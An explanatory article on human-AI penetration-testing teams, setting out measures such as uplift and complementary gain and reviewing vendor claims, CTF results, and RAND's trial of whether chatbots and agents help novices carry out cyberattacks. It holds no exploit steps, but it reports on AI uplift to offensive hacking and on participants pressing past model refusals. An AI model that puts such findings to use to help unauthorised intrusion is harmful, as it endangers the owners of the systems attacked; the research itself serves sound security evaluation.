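# Human-AI pentesting teams compared with humans or AI working alone

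## What a human-AI pentesting team is, and what counts as a gain

A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. Companies and public bodies pay for these tests to learn of weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Testers have long used software such as network scanners and password crackers. Since about 2023 they have also used large language models, which are programs that write text and code in response to typed requests. Some testers ask a model for the next command to try. Others supervise an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses its own commands and runs them through connected tools.

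Whether a human tester and an AI do better as a team depends partly on how they divide the work and partly on what the team is compared with. For example, a team can do better than the human working alone but worse than the AI working alone.

### The stages of a test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the tester and the client agree on targets and rules, and nobody touches the system. Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which the tester collects machine names and addresses, as well as staff names from public websites, and scans for open ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections. Programs that answer on those ports often reveal their version number, which the tester can look up in databases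 of known weaknesses. An automated scanner does this matching much faster than a person, but it raises many false alarms and may miss new or obscure flaws.

Next the tester tries to exploit a suspected weakness, which means using it to do something the system's owner never meant to allow. Success proves that the weakness is real, but often gives only limited access. The tester then looks around again from the new position, tries to gain more privileges and moves on to other machines, which is why NIST draws a loop from the attack phase back to discovery. According to NIST, most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access together than any one would alone. Such a combination forms an attack chain, a series of steps that must all succeed for the intrusion to reach its goal. For example, a tester might find a user name on a web page, guess that user's weak password, and use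 the account to open a backup file that contains an administrator's credentials.

The client pays for the report. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets for testing companies in its CHECK scheme, requires testers to confirm a weakness wherever possible, rate its risk in light of what the client stands to lose, and propose a remedy. They must not deliberately damage the system, and they must remove what they leave behind as far as they can. They may use automated scanners but must not rely on them heavily without enough interpretation. Much of the job therefore depends on judgement about the particular client.

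Much of the evidence on AI and hacking comes from capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), which are simpler than real pentests. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, and players prove they have solved it by submitting the flag. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a typical CTF at a university, with 17 new challenges in fields such as cryptography and web exploitation, 24 hours to solve them, and 300, 500 or 1,000 points for each depending on difficulty. Challenge designers plant the weakness, so players know there is something to find. Players work in a sandbox, where a crashed server harms no business, and the scoreboard rejects a wrong flag at once. They don't negotiate scope or write a report for a client. A CTF therefore measures finding and exploiting a weakness quite well, but covers very little of the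 rest of a tester's work.

### Four ways to pair a tester with a model

In the simplest arrangement, the person carries out the model's instructions. The tester pastes scan output into a chat window, the model replies with a command, and the tester runs it and pastes back the result to get the next one. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes the original PentestGPT of 2023 as a tool of this kind, in which people ran the commands, checked the output and corrected the strategy.

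A copilot advises a tester who already has a plan. The tester might decide to attack the login page, ask the copilot to explain an error message or draft a script, judge the reply, correct the script and run it, and then decide what to try next. This may look the same on screen as the previous arrangement, but here the tester chooses the next step. That can change during the day. Tang and colleagues logged 2,299 messages from their competition and found that teams handed over larger tasks as the hours passed.

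With an agent, the person no longer types the commands. Under sub-task guidance, the person breaks the goal into steps and assigns them one at a time. The first might be "list the open ports on this machine". The agent plans a command, runs it, reads the output and repeats until it has the list. The person then reads the list and assigns the next step, perhaps "look for a file of passwords on the web server". *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini and Mellia, 2024) tested both a fully autonomous agent and a semi-autonomous one that takes human input of this general sort. Step-by-step guidance can hide a great deal of human work. Somebody who tells the agent to look on the web server has already chosen which of a dozen machines to examine, so the agent's success shows that it can carry out a step, which is easier than choosing one.

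An agent can also receive the whole goal at the start and run alone while an operator, the person who directs, corrects or checks it, follows its log. The operator writes down the permitted targets and starts the run. If the agent repeats a failing command for an hour, the operator may suggest another approach. If it proposes a risky exploit, the operator approves or forbids it. When it reports a finding, the operator tries to reproduce it before the client hears of it. An intervention is anything the operator does during a run that changes what the agent does next, and a run may contain any number of interventions, including none. Tang and colleagues propose the name "pair hacking" for a version with only occasional steering and checking.

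Researchers use the word "team" for arrangements at least as varied as these. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five clusters and concluded that findings may not carry over from one cluster to another. Their distinction between reciprocal, sequential and pooled work fits pentesting well. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, as a tester does with a copilot. In sequential work, one member must act before the other can, as when an operator checks a finished run. In pooled work, each member contributes without contact with the other. Some definitions in that literature would count a chatbot as a tool rather than a teammate, but the comparisons below work the same way under either label.

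Pairing a human with an AI also doesn't guarantee that they have anything to offer each other. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adopts a rule from earlier work by Rastogi and colleagues that one should name the concrete source of a possible benefit, such as different information or abilities. In a pentest, the tester might know from the scoping meeting which database the client most fears losing, or the agent might be able to try hundreds of inputs in a few minutes. If the tester has no such knowledge and the agent's attempts duplicate what a scanner already does, there is little reason to expect a gain.

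### Uplift, complementary gain and the pooled result

Let H stand for what the human achieves alone, A for what the agent achieves alone and T for what the team achieves, all on the same measure. Let B be the number of findings that human and agent have in common when they work separately. Then:

Uplift = T − H

Complementary gain = T − max(H, A)

Pooled result = H + A − B

max(H, A) is the larger of H and A. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls uplift "human augmentation" and uses "human-AI synergy" for cases where the team beats both of its members. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) calls such synergy "complementary team performance". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses errors instead of successes and treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property. For pentesting, the size of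 the difference is worth measuring, since a client may care whether a team finds one extra flaw or ten.

In an invented example, a system has 20 flaws. A tester working alone finds 9, and an agent working alone finds 12, including 6 that the tester also found. The tester found 3 flaws that the agent missed, and the agent found 6 that the tester missed. Pooling their findings gives 9 + 12 − 6 = 15 flaws, which leaves 5 that neither found.

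Suppose the tester and agent now work as a team and find 14 flaws. The uplift is 14 − 9 = 5 and the complementary gain is 14 − 12 = 2, so the team has beaten each member working alone. It has still found one flaw fewer than the two would have found by working separately and combining their reports. If the team finds only 11, the uplift is 2 and the complementary gain is −1, which means that AI helped the tester but the client would have done better with the agent alone.

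Both teams could truthfully claim that testers find more flaws with AI, 56 per cent more in one case and 22 per cent more in the other. A tester who submitted the agent's list without reading it would report 12 flaws, for an uplift of 3 and a complementary gain of zero. The team that found 11 flaws by working together had a smaller uplift. Whenever the agent is the stronger member, uplift equals the complementary gain plus the agent's lead over the human (here 12 − 9 = 3). Uplift can therefore grow as agents improve, even if the person's contribution doesn't change.

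A team can find less than one of its members would alone if the tester rejects the agent's correct findings or spends the afternoon on a false lead from it. Vaccaro and colleagues point to both errors in the wider literature, too little reliance on the AI and too much. They also cite a set of experiments that used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 69. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81, the AI 73 and the combination 90. Uplift was larger for the hotel reviews, at 14 points against 9, but the complementary gain was −4 for the reviews and +9 for the birds. They hypothesise that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

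Averages across many experiments show the same split between uplift and complementary gain. The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments and expressed each result as a standardised difference, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better member working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the reviewing, and found differences of +0.53 and −0.35. These averages show that an uplift does not imply a complementary gain. They are weak evidence of how a pentesting team will perform, because the tasks varied widely and about 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 analysis concerned choices from a fixed set of options, which is not much like hacking.

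Pooling results works where each finding can be confirmed on its own. Anyone can merge two lists of confirmed flaws, but if a person says a hotel review is genuine and the AI says it is fake, merging their answers doesn't show who is right. Pooling also requires lists of findings, not just totals. The team that found 14 flaws may have found some of the five that neither member found alone and missed several that one of them did find, but you couldn't tell from the total.

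The pooled result is a demanding standard for a team when the task is to find a list of separate flaws, but it can be far too lenient when the task is a long attack chain. Suppose the agent can get into a network but cannot gain administrator rights there, while the tester could gain those rights but cannot get in. Each scores zero alone, so the pooled result is zero, yet together they complete the chain. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis leaves out studies of tasks that people or AI can manage only with the other's help.

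### The arms a comparison needs

An arm is a group of people or runs that work under the same conditions. Testing each claim about a team requires its own set of arms.

| Claim | Human alone | Agent alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers do better with AI (uplift) | needed | | needed |
| The person adds something to the agent | | needed | needed |
| The team beats its better member (complementary gain) | needed | needed | needed |
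| The team beats separate work (pooled result) | needed, with a list of findings | needed, with a list of findings | needed |

Many studies measure only uplift. Of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only 171 included a measurement of the AI working alone. Tang and colleagues did run autonomous agents on the same fresh challenges that their participants faced with a chat assistant, so they could compare assisted people with agents. But they did not randomly assign any players to compete without AI, so they could not cleanly estimate uplift.

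Studies need to check that the humans and agents meant to work alone actually do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 specialists who run trials of how much AI helps people, and heard that participants in the no-AI group can easily use a chatbot anyway. Suggested precautions include restricting laptops and letting participants admit to using AI without penalty after the study. One study may allow the human-alone group only a web search and another may allow specialised software, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows which tools that group had. If a researcher restarts a stuck agent with a hint, that run belongs in the team group, not the agent-alone group.

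The model can also change during a study. A specialist who was preparing a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that what appeared to be the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version. Testers differ in hacking skill and in experience with AI, so researchers should assign them to study arms at random. Nobody should attack the same system twice, because what they learned the first time would help them the second time.

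Giving each arm both equal time and equal money is difficult. Suppose a tester costs $800 a day and a day-long agent run costs $50, so the team costs $850. An agent-alone arm gets one run at equal time, but seventeen at equal money. Agents take different paths each time, so seventeen runs will usually find more flaws than one, and a complementary gain of 2 over a single run could disappear. Someone also has to check the claims from all seventeen runs, and the budget should include the cost of that checking. The pooled result avoids this problem at equal hours because its budget, like the team's, covers a full day of the tester and a full run of the agent. A study that reports the comparison at both equal time and equal cost lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice.

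### When the measures disagree

All the formulas assume a single measure, but pentesting has several. Researchers usually score CTFs by solve rate, the share of challenges or attempts that end in success. Nobody knows the total number of flaws in a real system, so there researchers count confirmed findings, perhaps giving more weight to serious ones. They may also record hours, cost and false reports. A team can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

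AI agents can be cheaper than human experts without being faster, as shown by the figures that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give for CAI, an agent framework built by Alias Robotics, where most of them work. Over 54 CTF challenges, the agents took about 31 hours in total and cost $109 in model fees, while human experts took nearly 15 days and cost $17,218 at €45 an hour. In cryptography, however, the agents took 2 hours 39 minutes and cost about $2, while the humans took 1 hour 14 minutes and cost about $60, so the better choice there depends on whether time or money matters more. The agents' overall speed advantage of 11 to 1 was also uneven across challenges. Reverse engineering, forensics and robotics account for 88 per cent of the human time, and the humans were faster on the challenges rated hardest.

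Speed can also mislead when a study averages it only over solved challenges. A team that gives up early on every difficult challenge will look fast but have a lower solve rate. Under a fixed deadline, speed and solve rate are more closely linked, because a team can use the time it saves on easy challenges to work on hard ones.

False reports can reverse a comparison based on flaws found. In the earlier example of a system with 20 flaws, the agent might report 12 real flaws and 18 false ones, while the team reports 11 real flaws and one false one. The complementary gain in flaws found is −1. But if the client's engineers need two hours to investigate each report, the agent's list takes them 60 hours and the team's takes 24, so the client might gladly accept one fewer real flaw to save the difference. CTF scores miss this almost entirely because a wrong flag wastes only a few seconds, while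 a wrong entry in a pentest report can waste hours. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly say of their own averages that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one statistical scale does not make them equivalent for a practical decision.

Damage is the hardest drawback to measure because it is rare. NIST warns that even experienced testers cannot remove the risk of putting a system out of action. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) argue that where rare errors are very harmful, it may make sense to keep people involved even if the AI does better on average. They suggest measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. A study with a few dozen runs in a sandbox is unlikely to capture rare damage. Counting the flaws found also leaves out damage that was prevented, such as when an operator stops a command that would have taken down a hospital's booking system.

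## Three views of what the person adds

People who build and study AI hacking tools disagree about how much the human tester still contributes. Some think a tester and an agent work best as a pair because each catches what the other misses. Others think the tester has become the slow part of the team. Sceptics reply that most published scores can't settle the argument because they don't separate the person's work from the agent's. Several of them all sell products that would look better if their own view were right, and a few hold more than one of these views.

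### The case for pairing

In March 2026 Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells practice labs for people and AI agents, published *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for heads of security. It recommends "hybrid teams: AI breadth and human depth". The company bases this recommendation on a November 2025 competition between teams with AI agents and teams without. It reports that agents helped most with structured tasks and less with challenges that called for improvisation. It also reports that the best team without agents solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with them solved 32. The briefing advises firms to send their hardest incidents to teams led by people, with AI testing several hypotheses in parallel.

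The top scores fit the idea that people have depth, but they fit poorly with the case for pairing. The top team with agents, which also had human overseers, scored 32, while the top team of people working without AI scored 36. There were 958 teams without agents and 120 with them, so the teams without agents had more chances to produce an outstanding one. Hack The Box reports no group of agents working alone, so its competition can't show what the overseers added.

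Aggarwal and Singh give more concrete examples in *Stanford's Test Proves the Point*. Both are executives at HackerOne, a company through which organisations pay outside hackers to report flaws in their systems. Their examples come from a study in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI had ten professional testers and six agent systems test the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. One server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its control page. The human testers gave up on it, but an agent working from the command line got in. Nearly 80 per cent of the testers found a critical flaw in the web interface of TinyPilot, a remote-control device, but every agent missed it because agents handled graphical interfaces badly.

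Testers and agents also made different kinds of errors. Some testers noticed a possible weakness and never came back to it, whereas the best agent system could assign up to eight sub-agents to separate leads. But agents sometimes claimed that a login had succeeded because the server returned status code 200, which only means that it handled the request. Testers who knew how websites behave recognised that the login had failed.

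Aggarwal and Singh conclude that clients need both human and AI testing, and say that HackerOne is expanding its own hybrid service. Their examples support buying two separate tests, since a client with both reports would have learned of the old server and the TinyPilot flaw. But the researchers did not pair anyone with an agent, so the study doesn't show what a tester and an agent would find together.

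The pooled result depends on how much the two sets of findings overlap. In the earlier example, a tester found 9 of 20 flaws and an agent found 12. Together they could have found as few as 12, if the agent found everything the tester did, or as many as 20, if they had only one flaw in common. If each flaw's chance of being on one list didn't depend on whether it was on the other, we would expect an overlap of 9 × 12 / 20 = 5.4 and a pooled result of about 15.6. Totals alone therefore can't show that people and agents miss different flaws.

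Working together can increase the overlap. A tester who reads the agent's list before starting may look only where the agent looked. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the overlap as a correlation between the two members' errors, and cites a finding by Lorenz and colleagues that social influence makes a group's judgements less diverse and can make them less accurate. The paper's model also includes how well a member can tell when its own judgement is reliable, which matters because a pair that can't tell whose answer to follow gains little from making different mistakes.

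Academics tend to argue for including people because agents overlook things. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) argued that practical AI pentesting still needed people, citing experiments by Happe and colleagues in which models found passwords but didn't use them, or kept repeating the same commands. A person watching could have noticed these failures. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and people aren't needed to catch such mistakes once agents stop making them. A person's knowledge of the client may stay useful for longer if the agent never receives it. Tang and colleagues also recommend occasional human steering, because people and agents in their competition did not always struggle with the same challenges.

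There is also good evidence from outside security that a person and a language model together can outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. In every condition, a standard mathematical method recommended an amount, and then a person, a language model, or a model followed by a person made the decision. Averaged over three versions of the task, the model and person together scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better single decision-maker, a gain of about 10 per cent. The reported chance of a result this good, if pairing gave no benefit, was about one in 10,000. Ordering stock has little in common with breaking into a network, but the result shows that adding a person can improve on what a language model does alone.

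### The case that the person is the bottleneck

XBOW's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting*, an undated page from a company that sells autonomous testing, describes tests in which the agent stops for a person to check its findings, then its exploits, and finally its report. XBOW acknowledges that these checks keep the agent within the agreed scope and help bring in knowledge of the client's business, but objects that they slow the test and raise its price. It expects them to become a liability for defenders once attackers use agents that don't pause for approval.

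To illustrate how large the delay could be with invented figures, suppose an agent runs 100 commands that take ten seconds each, about 17 minutes in all. If an operator needs two minutes to read and approve each command, the run takes more than three and a half hours, and even an infinitely fast agent would save only 17 minutes of that. If the operator instead supervises eight agents that each propose a command every half minute, the operator has less than four seconds for each proposal and will probably start approving them unread, at which point the client is paying for a safeguard that no longer works.

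The same problem is clearer when a person types the model's commands. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck in the original PentestGPT, and their own framework, CAI, removed it by letting agents run the commands themselves. They describe the person's role as moving from actor to operator and then to supervisor. Besides slowing the work by typing, the person also decides what information the model gets. Tang and colleagues blamed vague prompts and missing context, more than the model's reasoning, for many of their players' failures.

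Advocates of pairing could answer that the person should supply the strategy and leave the commands to the AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have tried to automate some of that strategy. Their G-CTR system uses a language model to turn the agent's logs into a map of possible attack paths, calculates the most promising moves for attacker and defender with game theory, and adds a short summary to the agent's instructions. In 44 tests on practice networks, the success rate rose from 20.0 to 42.9 per cent. They were testing their own system, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence. If the result holds up, software can supply some of the strategy that people now provide.

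Faster agents still leave work for people. The same paper predicts that agents will find weaknesses faster than organisations can deal with them, which would move the bottleneck from the tester to the client's engineers. It also warns that supervisors must stay good enough to take over a system they rarely operate, a problem familiar from aviation. XBOW still wants people to set the scope, review results and handle unusual cases. It therefore disagrees with HackerOne less than the marketing suggests. Both companies keep people involved, but XBOW would have them step in during a run only when needed.

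### What experiments in other fields suggest

The strongest general evidence against routine pairing is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than its better member alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). However, it beat both members by 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI alone, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger.

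When the AI was stronger than people, the combination still beat people alone by 0.74. Adding the AI's lead over the combination puts its lead over people alone at very roughly 1.3, so people gained a little over half of that advantage by working with it.

If that pattern carries over to hacking, agents don't have to get much better before pairing them with people stops helping. According to Aggarwal and Singh, the best agent in the university study already outscored nine of the ten professionals. The pattern would predict a gain from pairing that agent with the top tester and a loss from pairing it with most of the others.

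A simple model shows how the sign can flip without any change in the person's habits. Let *a* be the share of steps the agent gets right on its own, *r* the share of its wrong steps that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right steps that the person spoils. Then:

Change in the share of right steps = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*

If an operator corrects half of an agent's errors and spoils one in ten of its good steps, the net effect depends on how accurate the agent is. When the agent is right 60 per cent of the time, the operator adds 20 percentage points and takes away 6, a net gain of 14. When the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the operator adds 5 points and takes away 9, a net loss of 4. To improve the more accurate agent, an operator must correct its errors at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil its good steps.

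In hacking, *s* should be low because running an exploit shows whether it works, so a tester has little excuse for rejecting one that does. But an operator who steers the agent away from a promising machine in the middle of a run may never learn what it would have found there. The model also leaves out anything the agent would not have attempted, which is where advocates of pairing expect the person's best contributions.

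The experiments differ from pentesting in ways that may make the bottleneck view look stronger than it is. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. When people created something open-ended, combinations averaged 0.19 above the better of the two working alone. That was significantly better than for decision tasks, although the 0.19 gain could itself be chance. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could also be chance.

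Later evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022–23 alone, which might suggest that the shortfall was fading. Yet their update on generative AI found a larger shortfall. In that update, splitting the work between person and AI was associated with better results against both people alone and the better member, but this finding was exploratory and other features of the experiments may explain it. The update also doesn't confirm the change of sign, because its finding about which member is stronger concerns the gain over people alone.

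A common argument for human oversight is that people cope better than AI with cases unlike its training data. In a 2021 study described in *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues tested this on three difficult tasks and found that human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone, even on unfamiliar cases. Pentesters may do better, because they can investigate further before answering, but the argument still needs evidence from security work.

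### The lesson of chess

Chess players had a similar argument earlier. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which a person consults a chess program, or engine, but chooses the moves. Players nicknamed such pairs centaurs. Engines kept improving, and by 2006 one running on an ordinary computer had beaten the reigning world champion.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same players across conventional tournaments, centaur tournaments and engine tournaments, in which programs play by themselves but people select and tune them. Stronger chess players got better results in conventional play, but not when engines were involved. Lasting differences between players then came from how well they chose, adjusted and worked with their engines. This ability was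 unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill.

For pentesting, this suggests that the best hackers may not be the best at operating AI, and that a firm should test the two abilities separately. It supports the bottleneck view in that traditional expertise lost its value, and the pairing view in that people still made a difference. But evidence about why some centaurs beat others doesn't show that a centaur beats an engine playing alone.

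The evidence on that point is thin. The Spectator Australia describes today's engines as stronger than the human world champion, and notes that correspondence chess players may use them freely and think about a move for days or weeks. Contributors to the forum thread *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* say that humans still add value, for example by finding mistakes in opening books that engines don't easily spot, or by comparing several engines whose weaknesses they know. These are players' opinions rather than results from controlled matches.

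Chess also lacks some of the work that pentesters do. A chess engine has the whole board as input, and the rules define a win. An agent on a client's network has only the information it has discovered so far, and somebody has to tell it which systems are off limits and what damage the client would mind most. The history of chess is therefore a better guide to exploiting a known weakness than to planning a test or writing the report.

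### The case against the scores

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, disputes an assumption behind much of the evidence on both sides, that we know which results the agent produced. He distinguishes automation, in which a system carries out predefined tasks, from autonomy, in which it adapts to situations it wasn't programmed for. He fears that buyers who confuse the two will remove human oversight just where they need it.

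Mayoral-Vilches's paper adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0 the tester has no tools, and at level 1 the tester makes every decision and uses ordinary software. At level 2 a model suggests actions and a person carries them out, as with the original PentestGPT. A level 3 system runs whole attack sequences in some well-defined settings but needs people to handle unusual cases and confirm its findings. A level 4 system does the entire job, including proposing fixes, with minimal human help. A level 5 system would need no human help under any conditions, and in 2025 he knew of none that reached that level. He put the most advanced systems, including XBOW and his own company's CAI, at levels 3 to 4.

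Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, which reached the top of a HackerOne leaderboard in 2025. The company called it "fully autonomous" and said it required no human input. But XBOW's security team had reviewed its findings, about 1,060 of them, before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW had also built automatic validators, such as one that opens a web page in a browser to check whether an injected script runs. Mayoral-Vilches regards these as scripted tests that reduce false reports without making the system autonomous, and he credits the leaderboard result to people and AI together.

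Reviewing findings after the run can change the score, even though it isn't an intervention. Reviewers who delete false reports before anyone else sees them make the agent look more accurate without adding any real flaws to the list. How much credit they deserve depends on how many reports they rejected. The scale records only whether a person had a veto, so a team that rejected five findings in a thousand would be placed at the same level as one that rejected five hundred.

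Mayoral-Vilches also counts the developers who wrote the prompts, built the tools and shaped the agent's decisions. That is too broad if the aim is to measure what the operator adds. Every program has developers, and a client can reuse their work in the next test without hiring them again, but has to pay for the operator's time in every test. A useful score would report the operator's work and leave out the developers'.

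Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial stake in the dispute, since CAI competes with XBOW, and he expects the best results from experts and AI working together. His description of CAI has changed. In 2025 he called it semi-autonomous because complex cases still needed human insight, but in 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that agents built with it work from start to finish "without human intervention". Both descriptions could be true of different tasks, but readers can't check without a record of what people did in each run. He asks companies to publish such records, including complete logs, the agent's reasoning and the validators' output.

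Similar doubts apply to copilots. Isozaki and colleagues could not tell how much of PentestGPT's success came from its human user. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the agent without human help to measure its performance alone. The objection therefore applies to many published scores, but the question can still be answered.

### The questions that divide them

Both the pairing view and the bottleneck view predict that testers do better with AI than without it, so a positive result wouldn't show which view is right. The comparison matters mainly because a negative result would count against both views, and because the benefit of AI may vary with the tester's skill.

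The sharpest disagreement is over whether the team beats the agent working alone. Advocates of pairing expect the team to keep its advantage as agents improve. Those who see the person as the bottleneck expect that advantage to shrink and then become a disadvantage, at least when the person controls the agent step by step. Each new model can change the answer, so a result from 2024 may be of little use in judging a team formed today.

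Mayoral-Vilches suspects that people contributed more to the reported successes than the headlines imply. This matters for the other comparisons too, because if an "autonomous" agent had human help, its score as an agent working alone is too high and the team's gain over it is too small.

The pairing view should hold up relatively better on live networks than in CTFs, because it depends on judgement about the client's business, which a CTF hardly tests. The bottleneck view depends on speed, which may matter less on a live network, where a careless command can shut down a working server and the client's staff need days to deal with each finding.

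## Do testers do better with AI than without it?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI did somewhat better on an easy attack than people without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Almost nobody managed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

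AISI was worried about attackers, so the trial studied people below expert level rather than professional pentesters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers usually measure uplift to find out whether AI creates or increases a risk. Uplift also matters to pentesting firms, because a chatbot that would let a novice criminal break into a network could also help a firm train junior staff.

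### RAND's trial of chatbots

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND had 157 people attempt challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave half AI and assigned the rest to control groups without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges, according to a follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

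The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. Among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, the difference was 5 points. Most estimates of AI's effect on chain completion were not statistically significant, meaning differences this large would occur fairly often by chance even if AI had no effect.

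The uncertainty depends on how many people were in each group. Suppose 40 novices worked with AI and 40 without it, which is about what you would expect if half of the 157 participants were novices. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares who completed the chain with and without AI, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of people in the two arms. Then:

Standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If both completion rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 11 points, so the interval extends about 22 points each way. An uplift of 18 points would then have an interval from −4 to +40. If the completion rates were 20 per cent without AI and 38 per cent with it, the margin would be about 19.5 points and the interval would still include zero.

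With groups of that size, the result is consistent with AI doing nothing for novices and with AI raising their completion rate by 40 percentage points. RAND would have needed about 120 novices in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true uplift of 18 percentage points. The trial was too small to settle the question, so its non-significant result doesn't show that chatbots are useless to beginners.

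If people in the control group secretly used AI, a risk that trial specialists raised with Paskov and colleagues, the uplift would look smaller. For example, if one in five novices in the control group secretly used a chatbot and benefited as much as the novices who were given one, a true uplift of 18 points would appear as about 14. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, adds that bonuses for good results can tempt people to break the rules.

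The harder chains have a different problem, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. When nearly everyone fails both with and without AI, the measured uplift is close to zero however much the chatbot helped, because a participant who got halfway with AI counts as a failure just like one who gave up at the start.

RAND did find signs that AI helped along the way, and among novices the uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work on every step.

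Help at the start of a chain can have little effect on the final result. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a chain has five steps and a novice who reaches any of the last four has a 60 per cent chance of completing it. If AI raises the chance of completing the first step by 30 points, from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance of completing the whole chain rises only from about 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.6⁴) to about 10 per cent (0.8 × 0.6⁴). Professional testers already know how to start, so they would probably gain even less from this kind of help.

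AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison covers only people who finished, so it could understate the time saved if AI enabled some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up.

Refusals reduced the AI group's advantage. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Members of the public using a commercial chatbot would face similar delays. But a professional tester with permission to attack a system might get access to a model that refuses less, and could then gain more than RAND's participants did.

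These results also apply only to 2025 chatbots. In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to newer Claude models running as agents, and they solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

### A study of reverse engineering

Researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French institute EURECOM found a clearer benefit in a narrower task. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), tests how language models affect reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts usually start with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, but without the original names and comments.

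The study had 48 participants, 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each worked on two programs of similar size and difficulty, one imitating a server and the other an encrypted file manager. The researchers randomised the order of the programs and switched off the AI features for one of them at random. The default model was GPT-4o, but participants could switch to two related OpenAI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro. The models could summarise a function (a named section of code), suggest clearer names, identify well-known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat window.

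This design is more efficient than splitting people into two groups because each person is compared with themselves, so a talented analyst raises the average both with and without AI. Learning from the first program could still help with the second, but random ordering spreads that benefit across the two conditions.

Participants wrote an explanation of how to obtain the flag instead of submitting it. Two researchers independently marked each explanation out of 8, with points for details such as naming an encryption method or spotting a weak key, and agreed on 98 per cent of individual points. They divided each score by the time taken. Novices scored 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues put the increase at about 98 per cent, presumably from unrounded figures, since the rounded ones give 75 per cent. A difference this large would occur by chance alone about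 3 per cent of the time.

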